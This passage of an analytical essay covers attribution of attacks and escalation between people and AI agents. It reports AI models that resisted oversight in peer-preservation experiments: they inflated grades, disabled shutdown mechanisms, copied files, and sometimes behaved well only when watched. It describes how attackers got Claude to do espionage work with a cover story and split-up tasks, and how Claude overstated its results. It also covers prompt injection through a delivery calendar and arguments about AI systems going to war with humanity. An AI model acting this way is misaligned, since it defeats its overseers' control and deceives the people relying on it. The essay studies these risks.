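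Accounts differ on how close the United States came to acting on its suspicion. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) reports that investigators first attributed the intrusions to Iraq and that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The National Security Archive's account does not mention a strike team. John Hamre, then the deputy defence secretary, described more doubt about who was responsible. In *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, a report from the US military news service DVIDS, he recalls that after about a week officials thought the intruders were probably hackers, but could not be sure because part of the trail ran overseas.

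Hamre's version is more plausible as a description of what senior officials believed, since he was one of them. It also suggests that the mistake did less harm than it could have because the officials treated their first suspicion as unproven and kept investigating.

Investigators were right to follow the route through Emirnet, which was a real part of it. But they learned only which machine the traffic had come through, and many people could have used that machine. They were also right to wonder whether somebody was directing the intruders, though that person turned out to be another teenager.

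### The GTG-1002 campaign, 2025

In the Solar Sunrise case, investigators had to work backwards from the victims. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered an espionage campaign from the attackers' side, because they were using its model, Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state.

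The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small technical jobs that looked innocent on their own, and gave these to separate copies of Claude.

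Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and using that code to get in. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People also authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. Claude sometimes exaggerated its success, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

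Anthropic could see things that a victim could not. It had the attackers' cover story and could connect the attacks on about 30 targets. It could also see when people stepped in, and when operations came in bursts of several per second, too fast for anyone working by hand. A victim would have seen scans and log-ins on its own network. The attackers relied mainly on open-source security tools that anyone can download, so identifying the software would have revealed little about who was using it. The traffic might not have shown that Claude was involved at all.

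Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. But the company notes that it can see only how people use Claude, so it would have had no record of any work the group did with other companies' models. An attacker who runs an open model on their own computers leaves no record with any developer.

Unlike in the timber dispute, the attackers here ran the agents themselves, as far as Anthropic's account shows. They deceived the model but did not hijack someone else's agent, so there was no innocent operator to blame.

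It is harder for outsiders to judge whether a government directed them. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company made the attribution with "high confidence", but the company's full account does not explain the basis for it. The company may have good reasons for leaving this out, since publishing the clues would help the next group hide them. Still, a government that wanted to respond to China would need its own evidence.

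### How much a clue proves

A theory can fit a clue very well and still be more likely false than true. Suppose the furniture maker has found the man who tampered with the calendar and wants to know whether a rival timber merchant paid him. From past cases, it estimates that rivals are behind 20 per cent of such attacks and lone actors the rest. This starting estimate is called the *prior*.

Then a clue turns up. The man used a server that the rival also rents. The furniture maker would expect to see this in 90 per cent of cases in which the rival was responsible. But the server is cheap and popular, so it would also expect to see it in 30 per cent of cases involving a lone actor. Bayes' rule combines these numbers:

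P(rival | clue) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

Out of 100 attacks, the rival is behind 20, and 18 of those produce the clue. Lone actors are behind the other 80, and 24 of those produce it too. So the clue appears in 42 attacks, and the rival is responsible for 18 of them. Finding the clue raises the probability that the rival is responsible from 20% to about 43%, but a lone actor is still more likely.

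| Situation | Probability that the rival was responsible |
|---|---|
| Prior of 20%, one clue | 43% |
| Prior of 20%, two independent clues of equal strength | 69% |
| Prior of 50%, one clue | 75% |
| Prior of 20%, but the clue appears in 60% of lone attacks because some attackers plant it | 27% |

A second clue helps a lot only if it is independent of the first, so two reports that rely on the same server log count as one clue.

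The victim's initial suspicion matters just as much as the clue. If the two firms are already in a bitter dispute, the furniture maker may start by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival is responsible, and the same clue then raises that to 75 per cent. This may be reasonable, since enemies do attack each other. But it means that an outsider's act is most likely to be blamed on a rival when relations are already bad, which is when a mistake would do most damage. In February 1998 the coming confrontation with Iraq made an Iraqi attack more plausible, and the route through Emirnet seemed to confirm it.

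Whether 43 per cent is enough depends on what the furniture maker plans to do. It is easily enough to justify changing passwords or phoning the rival to ask about the server. It is too low to justify a public accusation, because the rival is more likely than not to be innocent and may well retaliate.

### When nobody is sure who attacked

Baliga and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to study what happens when potential attackers know that the victim is guessing who attacked. Their model has several potential attackers and one defender, and at most one attacker gets a chance to strike. That attacker knows his gain from an attack, *x*, and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against him.

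The defender has to infer the attacker's identity from a signal, such as the location of a server or the style of some malicious code, and the signal may be misleading. She may think there was an attack when there was none (a false alarm), miss an attack (a detection failure), or blame the wrong attacker (misidentification).

Retaliating brings the defender a benefit *y*, minus a cost of 1 if she has picked an innocent target. If β is the probability that a suspect is guilty, retaliating against him is worth

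y − (1 − β)

on average, so she does it when *y* is greater than 1 − β. In the furniture maker's case β is 0.43, so retaliation would be worthwhile only if its benefit came to more than 57 per cent of the cost of a mistake.

The attacker compares his gain with how much an attack *raises* his risk of retaliation. If that risk is 60 per cent when he attacks and 20 per cent when he doesn't, because the defender sometimes blames him wrongly, attacking adds only 40 percentage points. He will attack whenever his gain, *x*, is above 0.4. Blaming people wrongly therefore gives them less reason not to attack.

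#### How one attacker encourages others

Suppose a clue fits two suspects equally well. If they attack equally often, each has a 50 per cent chance of being the culprit. If the first starts attacking twice as often as the second, his chance of being the culprit rises to 67 per cent and the second's falls to 33 per cent. The second can then attack with less fear of retaliation, so he attacks more. When there are more than two potential attackers, the most notorious one draws suspicion away from all the others in the same way.

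Some attackers imitate someone notorious. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a natural suspect because it had attacked Sony Pictures. In an interview with MIT News, Wolitzky warned that "focusing your attention on the most likely culprits could be a big mistake."

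The same could happen with AI agents. If one company's purchasing agents are notorious for cancelling orders at the last minute, a saboteur has a reason to make his cancellations look like theirs. If merchants then automatically blame that company, saboteurs who imitate it will have even less to fear.

#### When better detection backfires

Better evidence usually helps a defender, but Baliga and colleagues found exceptions. In one of their invented examples, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked.

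At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. It also misses a third of Saudi attacks, while a third look Saudi and a third look Israeli. Iran is certain who did it when an attack looks Saudi, but only 76 per cent sure when it looks Israeli, which is just enough for it to retaliate. The threat of retaliation limits Israel to 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia to half.

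Then Iran improves its detection, so that it no longer misses any Israeli attacks. The newly detected attacks, however, look Saudi. This has several effects:

1. When an attack looks Saudi, Iran now has only a 38 per cent chance of being right if it blames Saudi Arabia. It stops retaliating after such attacks.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer has enough to fear, so it uses every opportunity to attack.
3. Some of those extra attacks look Israeli. Iran's confidence after an attack that looks Israeli falls from 76 to 62 per cent, so it stops retaliating after these as well.
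4. Israel also starts using every opportunity. Iran now detects more attacks, suffers more of them and retaliates against none.

Looking for certainty can also make attacks more likely. In another example, the United States discovers code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in just a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the code is missing, American officials now think a false alarm is more likely, so they retaliate less often. North Korea's probability of attacking then rises from 25 to 33 per cent.

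Other improvements always help in the model, including cutting false alarms and detecting more attacks for which the defender can correctly identify the attacker. A merchant may therefore gain little from an alarm that flags more suspicious orders unless it also helps show who was behind them.

#### What the model leaves out

The deterrence model's game ends as soon as the defender retaliates, so an innocent target suffers the loss but never strikes back. In the timber dispute, however, the wrongly accused furniture maker can sue, withhold payment or persuade others to join a boycott. The model therefore understates the harm from a mistake unless that harm already includes the effects of everything the innocent party might do next.

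Retaliating against a hijacked agent's operator also does nothing to deter the hijacker, and it may help him if he wants the two firms to fight.

One result applies to instructions that operators write in advance. A defender who can commit to a policy will generally deter more attacks by promising to retaliate more often after some kinds of evidence. But after ambiguous evidence, it may be best to promise less retaliation than she would otherwise have chosen. So the model does not support instructing an agent to strike back at every suspected attack, even though it leaves out counter-retaliation.

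### Conflicts started by a third party

An outsider might exploit these mistakes to set two other parties against each other, which is called *catalytic escalation*. During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small nuclear power might start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union and escape unharmed.

Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that non-state actors could now try to trick a government into using its nuclear weapons, without having to build or steal one themselves. In the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, Johnson describes how a group could flood social media with false satellite images of missile launchers on the move, or slip a faked video of generals planning an attack into a rival's intelligence system.

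In what Johnson calls a "double-sided" attack, a third party attacks two states and leads each to blame the other. Both have suffered damage, so each sees its own retaliation as self-defence and the other's as unprovoked.

A false report provoked a public nuclear warning in 2016. A news site claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan had them too. Israel's defence ministry said that the story was false, and the dispute went no further.

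Johnson acknowledges that many people considered catalytic nuclear war unworkable, partly because a terrorist group was unlikely to get a nuclear weapon. He answers that objection fairly well, since fake evidence is much easier to obtain than a bomb. His case that the fake evidence would work is weaker, because both governments would have to believe it and at least one would have to attack before checking with the other. Johnson admits that tampering with nuclear warning systems is probably still beyond less sophisticated groups, and that in his scenarios a government might expose the deception or reassure its rival in time.

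The historical record also supports the sceptics. No catalytic nuclear war has ever happened. In 2008, a call from someone posing as India's foreign minister led Pakistan to put its air force on alert, but it did not start a war. These cases can't show how governments would behave with much less time to decide, which is Johnson's main concern, but his evidence on that point comes largely from fictional scenarios.

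The objection is much weaker in a commercial dispute. The outsider who hijacked the purchasing agent needed only a delivery calendar, and his attack doesn't depend on anyone launching a missile. He deceived only one agent, but the effect is close to that of a double-sided attack because both firms can support their accusations with genuine logs. In Anthropic's experiment, agents disguised malicious code as another agent's without anyone telling them to.

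### Identifiers and activity records

Engineers are trying to make agents easier to trace by giving each one its own identity and recording what it does. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how this could work using mostly existing internet standards. Their proposal has four main steps:

1. The operator gives each agent a unique identifier, which looks rather like a web address.
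2. An automated system checks the agent's software and surroundings. If they pass, it issues a credential that ties the identifier to a secret cryptographic key. The credential expires quickly, and the system keeps renewing it.
3. When the agent contacts another system, it proves that it holds the key.
4. The other system decides what the agent may do and records the request under its identifier.

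The language model itself never gets access to the credentials, so hidden instructions cannot persuade it to give them away.

This is much better than what many operators do now. *Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that operators often give agents fixed keys that work for anyone who has a copy. A thief who copies a short-lived credential has much less time to use it. People also lend agents their own passwords, and then the records may not show whether a person or a program acted.

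*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each copy of an agent its own identifier, so that investigators can tell otherwise identical agents apart. It also recommends recording each agent's actions, the messages it passes on, its intermediate results and the relevant context, so that investigators can reconstruct how something went wrong.

In the timber dispute, the most useful record would be a log of what the purchasing agent had read. It could show that instructions had arrived through the delivery calendar shortly before the first cancellation, whereas a log of orders would only confirm that the agent placed and cancelled them.

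*Who Owns This Agent?* calls for a system in which a victim reports a suspicious interaction and the company supplying the model quickly traces it to the session that produced it. Operators would have to reveal their identities only when something went wrong.

#### Where standards stand in 2026

None of this is yet an established standard for agents. The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues is a July 2026 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. By September, one of the task force's working groups had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version.

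NIST has moved more slowly. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for advice on a possible project to demonstrate agent identity in practice. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a talk for 10 November, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and still describes the project as "planned".

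The first phase of NIST's project will also leave out the merchant's problem. It will focus on agents inside an organisation that can control both them and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues put off the question of outside agents from untrusted sources. This is a sensible place to start, but disputes like the one over the timber begin when an outside agent makes contact.

Identifiers also create risks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could steal them or use them to single out particular agents and their users. In the model of imperfect attribution, attackers prefer to imitate parties that are easy to identify, because evidence pointing to such a party is especially convincing. A reliable identifier could similarly make an agent more attractive to a hijacker, since everyone would trust that its messages came from its operator.

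#### Why a valid identifier does not rule out hijacking

When the purchasing agent cancels an order, its credential can prove that the message came from an agent holding the right key, but not whether the agent was following the furniture maker's instructions or the outsider's. In a prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need to steal or forge anything, because the real agent sends the message with its own credential.

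Checking the agent's software before issuing the credential does not solve this either, because hidden text in a calendar leaves the software and the model's weights unchanged and may arrive after the check. Booth and colleagues therefore list prompt injection as a separate problem from identification, and ask how to prevent it and how to limit the damage afterwards.

An identifier can help show which agent acted and who operates it. Investigators also need records of what the agent read and what its operator asked it to do, so they can tell whether someone hijacked it. If someone did, they may need bank records, private messages or a confession to learn whether anyone directed the hijacker, and the agent's logs are unlikely to contain these.

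The merchant's best first step is to contact a person at the furniture maker through a channel the agent does not control. The furniture maker can then look for the tampering in its own records. But it may be reluctant to show those records to a company accusing it of sabotage. The merchant also has reason to be wary of what it sees, because a dishonest customer would also say that its agent had been hijacked. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. Even a perfect log would help only if both firms agreed to let someone read it before they retaliated.

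## From a quarrel between individuals to a conflict between groups

Suppose the timber merchant learns that an outsider hijacked the purchasing agent, and the two firms settle their dispute. Other merchants may still refuse to deal with anyone who buys through an AI agent, because the next hijacking could cost them just as much. One man's attack would then have led to a dispute between merchants and the buyers who use AI agents.

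Fearon and Laitin (1996), in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, modeled how a quarrel between individuals becomes a conflict between groups, mainly to explain why it usually doesn't. They point out that peace between ethnic groups is far more common than large-scale violence, although journalists and scholars give the opposite impression. In any mixed town, members of different groups sometimes cheat or injure each other, but most of these quarrels stay between the people involved.

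### Two groups and a chance to cheat

The model has two groups, whose members meet in random pairs each round. A share *m* of each person's meetings is with members of the other group, and the rest are with members of their own. In each meeting, both people choose at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat, and the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

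| Your choice | The other person cooperates | The other person cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Cheat | 2 | 0 |

*Each cell shows your own payoff.*

When two people meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. People cooperate only if cheating today will leave them worse off later, so it matters who finds out.

People in a close community gossip, so they know how members of their own group have behaved. They can see that a stranger belongs to the other group, but they can't tell its members apart or find out what they have done before. A victim therefore can't single out the outsider who cheated him. He can retaliate against the whole group or leave the matter to the offender's own people, and either custom can keep the peace.

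### Reprisals against everyone

In a *spiral equilibrium*, one offence ends cooperation between the groups. People then cheat every outsider they meet because they expect outsiders to cheat them. Both sides know this would happen, so they cooperate. It is an equilibrium because nobody can do better by changing only their own conduct.

Whether the fear is strong enough depends on how much people care about the future. Let δ be the weight a person gives to the next round compared with this one, so that δ = 0.9 means a point next round is worth 0.9 of a point now. Let *t* be what a lone cheat gets, which is 2 in the table. Cheating an outsider gains him *t* − 1 once. If cooperation between the groups then ends for good, he loses 1 point in every later meeting with an outsider, or *m* points a round on average. He will behave if

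t − 1 ≤ mδ/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the sum of those later losses. It is small when the groups rarely meet, because they have little trade to lose.

### Punishment by one's own side

Under *in-group policing*, the victim's group does nothing and the offender's own group punishes him. In the simplest version the punishment lasts one round. If he meets one of his own people in that round, that person cheats him and he has to put up with it. Let *s* be what a victim of cheating loses, which is 1 in the table. The offender then gets −*s* instead of 1, and the chance of such a meeting is 1 − *m*, so he will behave if

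t − 1 ≤ δ(1 − m)(1 + s)

He must also accept the punishment. Cheating back would immediately save him *s* but lead to another round of punishment, so *s* must be no larger than the same right-hand side. The punishers already have an incentive to punish him, because they gain a lot by cheating someone who cooperates.

With the payoffs in the table, the two arrangements need different amounts of patience.

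| Share of meetings with the other group | Smallest δ for a spiral equilibrium | Smallest δ for in-group policing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 0.63 | Cannot hold |

*Cooperation between the groups ends for good in the spiral equilibrium. Punishment lasts one round under in-group policing.*

In-group policing suits groups whose members deal mostly with each other. When a person deals mostly with outsiders, the rest of his group meets him too rarely to punish him properly.

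### What one mistake costs

As long as nobody offends, the two arrangements look exactly alike. The difference shows when something goes wrong by accident.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 30 per cent of meetings, or 30 a round, are between the groups. A man delivers the wrong goods by mistake, and his customer takes it for fraud. Under in-group policing, his own group punishes him for a round, so he loses an average of 1.4 points, while everyone else carries on as before.

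In a spiral equilibrium, after the customer's original loss of 2 points, all 30 mixed meetings fail in every later round. Each meeting used to earn both people a point, so the groups lose 60 of the 200 points they used to earn each round.

Even rare mistakes can do this. If one mixed meeting in a thousand goes wrong by accident, cooperation will last about 34 rounds on average before it collapses. The groups could limit the damage by agreeing to shorter reprisals, but these would also be a weaker deterrent.

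Blood feuds are the best-known case of reprisals that go beyond the offender. Fearon and Laitin draw on studies of feuding in Albania and Montenegro, where a murdered man's relatives might kill the murderer's brother or cousin. The Ottoman Empire relied more on in-group policing. It left its Christian and Jewish communities, known as millets, largely to run their own affairs, under religious leaders who kept order among their members and answered for them to the state. Those leaders had good reason to be strict, because trouble with Muslims could bring reprisals on the whole community. Fear of a spiral thus helped make the policing work, and real societies probably often mix group reprisals and in-group policing.

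In-group policing works only if the victims believe the punishment will happen. Pakistan's slow prosecution of the planners of the Mumbai attacks gave India little reason to believe it would.

### People and AI agents as the two groups

Fearon and Laitin wrote about people, so we have to infer what their model implies for AI agents. We should first check what each side can observe.

People can rarely tell agents apart, so someone cheated by one agent can easily come to distrust them all, as in the model.

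An agent may have trouble telling one human from another, because it sees only an account or an email address, and one person may have twenty of those. A hijacked agent also writes under its operator's name. But an agent can look up a named person in seconds, as MJ Rathbun did with Shambaugh, which no villager in the model could do with a stranger. So an agent may be able to confine its response to one person when the name is real, but will harm an innocent person when it isn't. It also needs a record of past dealings, and an agent that starts each task with an empty memory has none unless its operator supplies one.

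Police and AI companies already act against some human attackers. Los Angeles police arrested a man over the attack on a driverless taxi, and Anthropic banned the accounts behind the GTG-1002 campaign. But the district attorney's office in Denver doubted that throwing eggs at Waymo's cars was a crime, and police will find it much harder to catch a hijacker in another country. An operator that sees attackers go unpunished has more reason to let its agents respond on their own.

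Policing agents is mostly up to their operators, who can switch them off, take away their credentials and pay for the damage. Other agents can do little to police them by refusing to cooperate. An agent that sells timber to the public almost always deals with people, so it is in the bottom row of the table. Punishing the agent itself also does little, since a fresh copy with no memory of the punishment may replace it, so the punishment has to reach someone who will change how the agent works.

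An agent acts for a person or a company, so the two groups in such a conflict may really be people who use agents and people who don't. The merchants' boycott would be a conflict of this kind, and the online quarrel over MJ Rathbun's article was roughly one too.

A spiral equilibrium between people and agents looks unworkable because agents deal with so many people. Suppose a network of agents handles 30,000 dealings an hour and one in a thousand is mistaken for an offence, which makes 30 false offences an hour. If each one set off reprisals against everyone on the other side, cooperation would last a couple of minutes.

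The agents might also come to treat humans as a group even if no human has wronged them. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* is a 2026 paper on a bias in AI agents that its subtitle calls "belief-dependent". If the bias depends on what an agent believes, an attacker may be able to trigger it by giving the agent false beliefs.

### The bargaining model of war

A boycott of AI buyers would be expensive, but much less serious than a war. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a 2025 paper in *AI and Society* by Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues that people and AI systems could go to war. The paper is about future systems, rather than agents that order timber, whose goals conflict with ours, which can reason about what an opponent will do, and which are about as powerful as humanity. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have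 no need to bargain with us.

The argument assumes that AI systems and people will have conflicting goals. Many AI researchers are working to prevent this, but Goldstein doubts that they will succeed. Developers can't write a goal directly into a model, because it picks up its goals indirectly in training. And whatever goal a system ends up with, more power and resources would help it achieve that goal, and people want those too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend this view against critics who find it plausible that AI systems will become extremely powerful and leave humanity alone because people have given them human values. If those critics are right, the rest of the argument doesn't apply.

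Most conflicts of interest don't end in war, however, because war is wasteful. Goldstein's main tool is a model of bargaining that Fearon set out in 1995, a year before the article with Laitin. Two sides, A and B, want shares of a pot worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes the pot, but the fighting destroys a fraction *d* of it. If A wins with probability *p*, fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A on average and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. A deal that gives A the share *x* is better than war for both sides whenever

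p(1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

Say the odds are even and a war would destroy 20 per cent of the pot. Each side then expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. A will take any share above 0.4, and B will accept any deal that leaves it more than 0.4, so any split between 0.4 and 0.6 beats war. (Goldstein's paper gives the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which must be a slip, since in this example it would leave no range at all.)

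The range is *d* wide whatever the odds. A weak side gets a worse deal than a strong one, but there is always a deal that both prefer to fighting. Wars happen anyway, so something in the model must fail in practice. Goldstein thinks three kinds of failure are especially likely between people and AI.

### Disagreement about who would win

The calculation assumed that both sides agree on the odds. If each instead thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from war. Those expectations add up to 1.28, but the pot is only 1, so no split can give both sides as much as they expect from war.

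| A's estimate of its own chances | B's estimate of its own chances | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.28 |

*A war would destroy 20 per cent of the pot. A deal is possible if the total is below 1.*

A deal can still exist when both sides are somewhat overconfident. With these losses, one exists as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 125 per cent. A more destructive war would raise that limit.

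Goldstein gives many reasons why the odds of winning would be hard to judge. A benchmark score can't be turned into a chance of victory. There has never been a war between people and AI to learn from, and such a war might be fought over data and networks instead of land. Biological weapons would do nothing to a computer. Even developers have little insight into how their models reach decisions, and models can behave quite differently outside test conditions.

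Goldstein argues that people and AI systems may disagree about who would win a conflict, because they may analyse the same evidence in different ways, either side may bluff, and many people will assume an AI can never be anything but obedient. Someone who assumes this puts the human chance of winning at 100 per cent and sees no reason to bargain. Goldstein admits that uncertainty alone may not cause disagreement, since two sides that find the odds equally hard to judge may settle on similar guesses.

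That last point is the strongest because it explains why both sides would be overconfident, which is the dangerous mistake. Differences in method could just as easily make both sides too pessimistic, which would make a deal easier to reach. If each side gave itself a 30 per cent chance of winning, each would settle for anything above 0.24.

### Power that shifts

Two sides may agree on their odds of winning today and still fight if they expect those odds to change. The side that expects to grow weaker may fight early because the other side can demand better terms later, whatever it promises now.

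Suppose people and AI systems have a pot of 1 to divide every year for ten years. The AI systems would have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war this year, and a 90 per cent chance from next year on. A war destroys 20 per cent of the pot in every remaining year, and the winner takes the rest. If people fight now, they can expect to get 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.

If the two sides make peace, the AI systems could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year from fighting later, so people can hope for at most 0.28 in each later year. Even if the AI systems hand over the whole pot this year, people get at most 1 + 9 × 0.28 = 3.52, which is less than they could expect from attacking at once. An equal split every year would give each side 5, which both prefer to war, but the AI systems cannot commit to it.

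This is a *preventive war*. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and he notes that some scholars attribute the First World War to Germany's fear of Russia's growing strength.

He expects AI to gain power quickly for three reasons. Models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power. They sometimes gain an ability suddenly. AI systems can also help build better AI systems, so each improvement may speed up the next. He thinks the sudden jumps are among the most dangerous. Fearon has argued that when power shifts gradually, the two sides can keep adjusting the terms and avoid war.

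Some deals would themselves shift power between people and AI systems. If AI systems agreed to let people install an off-switch, they would be weaker from then on and less able to make people keep their side of the deal. A deal that let AI systems improve themselves would have the opposite effect. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either point.

Goldstein's argument depends on the AI systems having something to lose by waiting, or on people seeing the change coming and being willing to act on it. So far people have mostly reacted to more capable models by buying access to them. That may be because they don't expect a fight, in which case the argument doesn't yet apply, or because they aren't looking far ahead.

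### Missing places to stop

A war may stay limited after it begins. Goldstein models the choice to limit it as another stag hunt. If both sides hold back, each gets 0.4, and if both fight all out, each gets 0.1. A side that fights all out against an opponent who holds back gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. As with Rousseau's hunters, restraint is better only if the other side is more likely than not to hold back.

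Schelling argued that *focal points* make each side confident enough. These are solutions that stand out so clearly that people settle on them without discussion. If you ask several people to pick the same number above zero without talking to each other, most choose 1. In war, the water's edge or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons can serve as a focal point. Such limits work best when they apply to both sides, as when each country spares the other's cities partly to protect its own.

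AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, and any copy might be able to fight. People may therefore have nothing they could agree to spare in return for their own safety. Data centres are also often in or near cities, where an attack on them could kill many people.

This seems to overstate the difference. AI systems need electricity, chips and buildings, all in places people can find on a map. A ban on attacking power stations would be a clear limit that benefits both sides, since hospitals run on the same grid. Goldstein is right that no such custom exists yet, but one could plausibly develop.

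### What a single attack could change

In the bargaining model of war, an isolated act matters only if it changes what one side believes or what it can credibly promise. Kicking a delivery robot, or a hijacking in which two firms lose some timber, doesn't otherwise change the odds of winning a war or what each side would lose by fighting, so every deal that was better than war still is.

An attack might change beliefs about who would win a conflict if it revealed a weakness. Suppose both sides put their chances at 50 per cent, and then someone disables a whole fleet of agents with one message. People raise their estimate to 80 per cent, but the AI systems stay at 50 because they have already fixed the fault. People now want at least 0.64 of what is in dispute and the AI systems at least 0.40, which adds up to more than the whole. If the AI systems had also lowered their own estimate, to 20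 per cent, people would have got a better deal.

An attack can also undermine an agreement between groups. Suppose people and AI systems have agreed not to attack each other, and one man attacks an AI agent. The agreement can survive if other people punish him, but if they say they can't control him, or cheer him on, their promise is less reliable than it seemed. This connects Fearon's two models, because in-group policing is one way for a group to show that it can keep its promises.

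Goldstein assumes that both sides act rationally, and calls this a worst case because they might fight even then. But angry or frightened people might fight for worse reasons. He mentions that ethnic groups that have lived together peacefully can turn violent when one starts to fear for its survival, and that leaders may blame AI for lost jobs to distract voters. An attack that doesn't change either side's odds of winning a war could still feed that kind of fear. Millions saw the video of three men smashing a robot in Sacramento described as a defence of the world, though it didn't show that people would win a war against AI.

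### Could agents act as a group?

All of this requires the AI systems to be a party to the conflict, roughly as a state is. Goldstein describes how they might become one. They could begin by going on strike at companies that use AI workers, and go on to pool money for research that benefits them all and vote online on joint decisions. They might then pay for a police force to protect themselves, and later collect taxes. He adds that they wouldn't strictly need a government, since most wars today are civil wars and loosely organised systems might still fight as guerrillas, especially in a weak state.

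No AI system is known to have done any of these things. The closest evidence comes from experiments that test whether one model will protect another.

#### Models that protected other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, tested eight models in situations where doing their job would get another AI agent shut down. In one test, the model had to report on and grade a year of the other agent's financial results. The figures showed steady losses, which under the company's rules meant a C and therefore shutdown. In another, the model had to move recent files off a server that was about to close, and the file containing the other agent was too old to qualify.

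Nobody asked the models to protect anyone. In Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Song explains that the models learned about the other agent from documents they came across during the task. These documents described how well the model and the other agent had worked together, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

All eight models sometimes protected the other agent by raising its grade, switching off the shutdown mechanism or copying its files to another server. In the most extreme condition, the rate of such behaviour reached 99 per cent. Some models behaved properly only when they appeared to be watched. The models did more for agents that had cooperated, but they also protected some that had not.

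Critics doubt that this has much to do with loyalty. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai points out that models learn from human writing and that "humans are protective by default". The models may just be imitating how people treat a colleague. Other critics suspect that the models recognised the situation as a test. Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, considers it more robust to say that "models are just doing weird things". Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) raises the possibility that training meant to stop a model from harming people also makes it reluctant to "harm" a program.

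Potter replies that the researchers never claimed the models had a real motive to protect each other, and that "peer-preservation" names only the outcome. That is a fair defence of the study, but without a claim about motive, the result is only weak evidence for Goldstein's premise, because we can't infer from an outcome in a grading exercise which side a model would take in a conflict.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a later replication, tested this more directly. It confirmed the main effect in five of the models, although some of the rates were quite different. It then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, it found no significant difference between their willingness to bend the rules for a person and for an AI.

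This is the best evidence against reading the result as group loyalty, which would mean treating one's own side better than the other. It fits both models imitating kind colleagues and models being too reluctant to cause harm, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. In Anthropic's contest, copies of the same model sabotaged each other until they found a reason to stop, which is also evidence against automatic solidarity.

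The finding is still bad news for policing AI, because companies increasingly use one AI to check another. Song warns in Axios that if the monitor protects its peer, "the entire oversight architecture breaks". It makes no difference to the victim whether a monitor hides a failure out of loyalty or misplaced kindness. Some Claude models did refuse the task openly, so a person could have stepped in.

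#### The argument over AI "civilizations"

The largest known case of agents working together is the intrusion into Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated through an improvised message board. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" had risen at OpenAI in three months. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) suggests that the comparison to civilizations caught on because it was easy to understand. The agents communicated in English, so their messages looked like people talking.

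In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects to the whole picture. He describes an agent as an ordinary program that runs in a loop. The program sends a language model a request for the next step, carries out that step, adds the result to the next request and repeats. When the requests get too long, the program starts further loops for parts of the job, so on his account a "swarm" is mainly a way to keep requests short.

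He also distrusts the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI and others had quoted. Studies have found that a model's stated reasons may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Models are also trained on many stories about rebellious machines, and tend to write in that style when a prompt mentions that they are AI.

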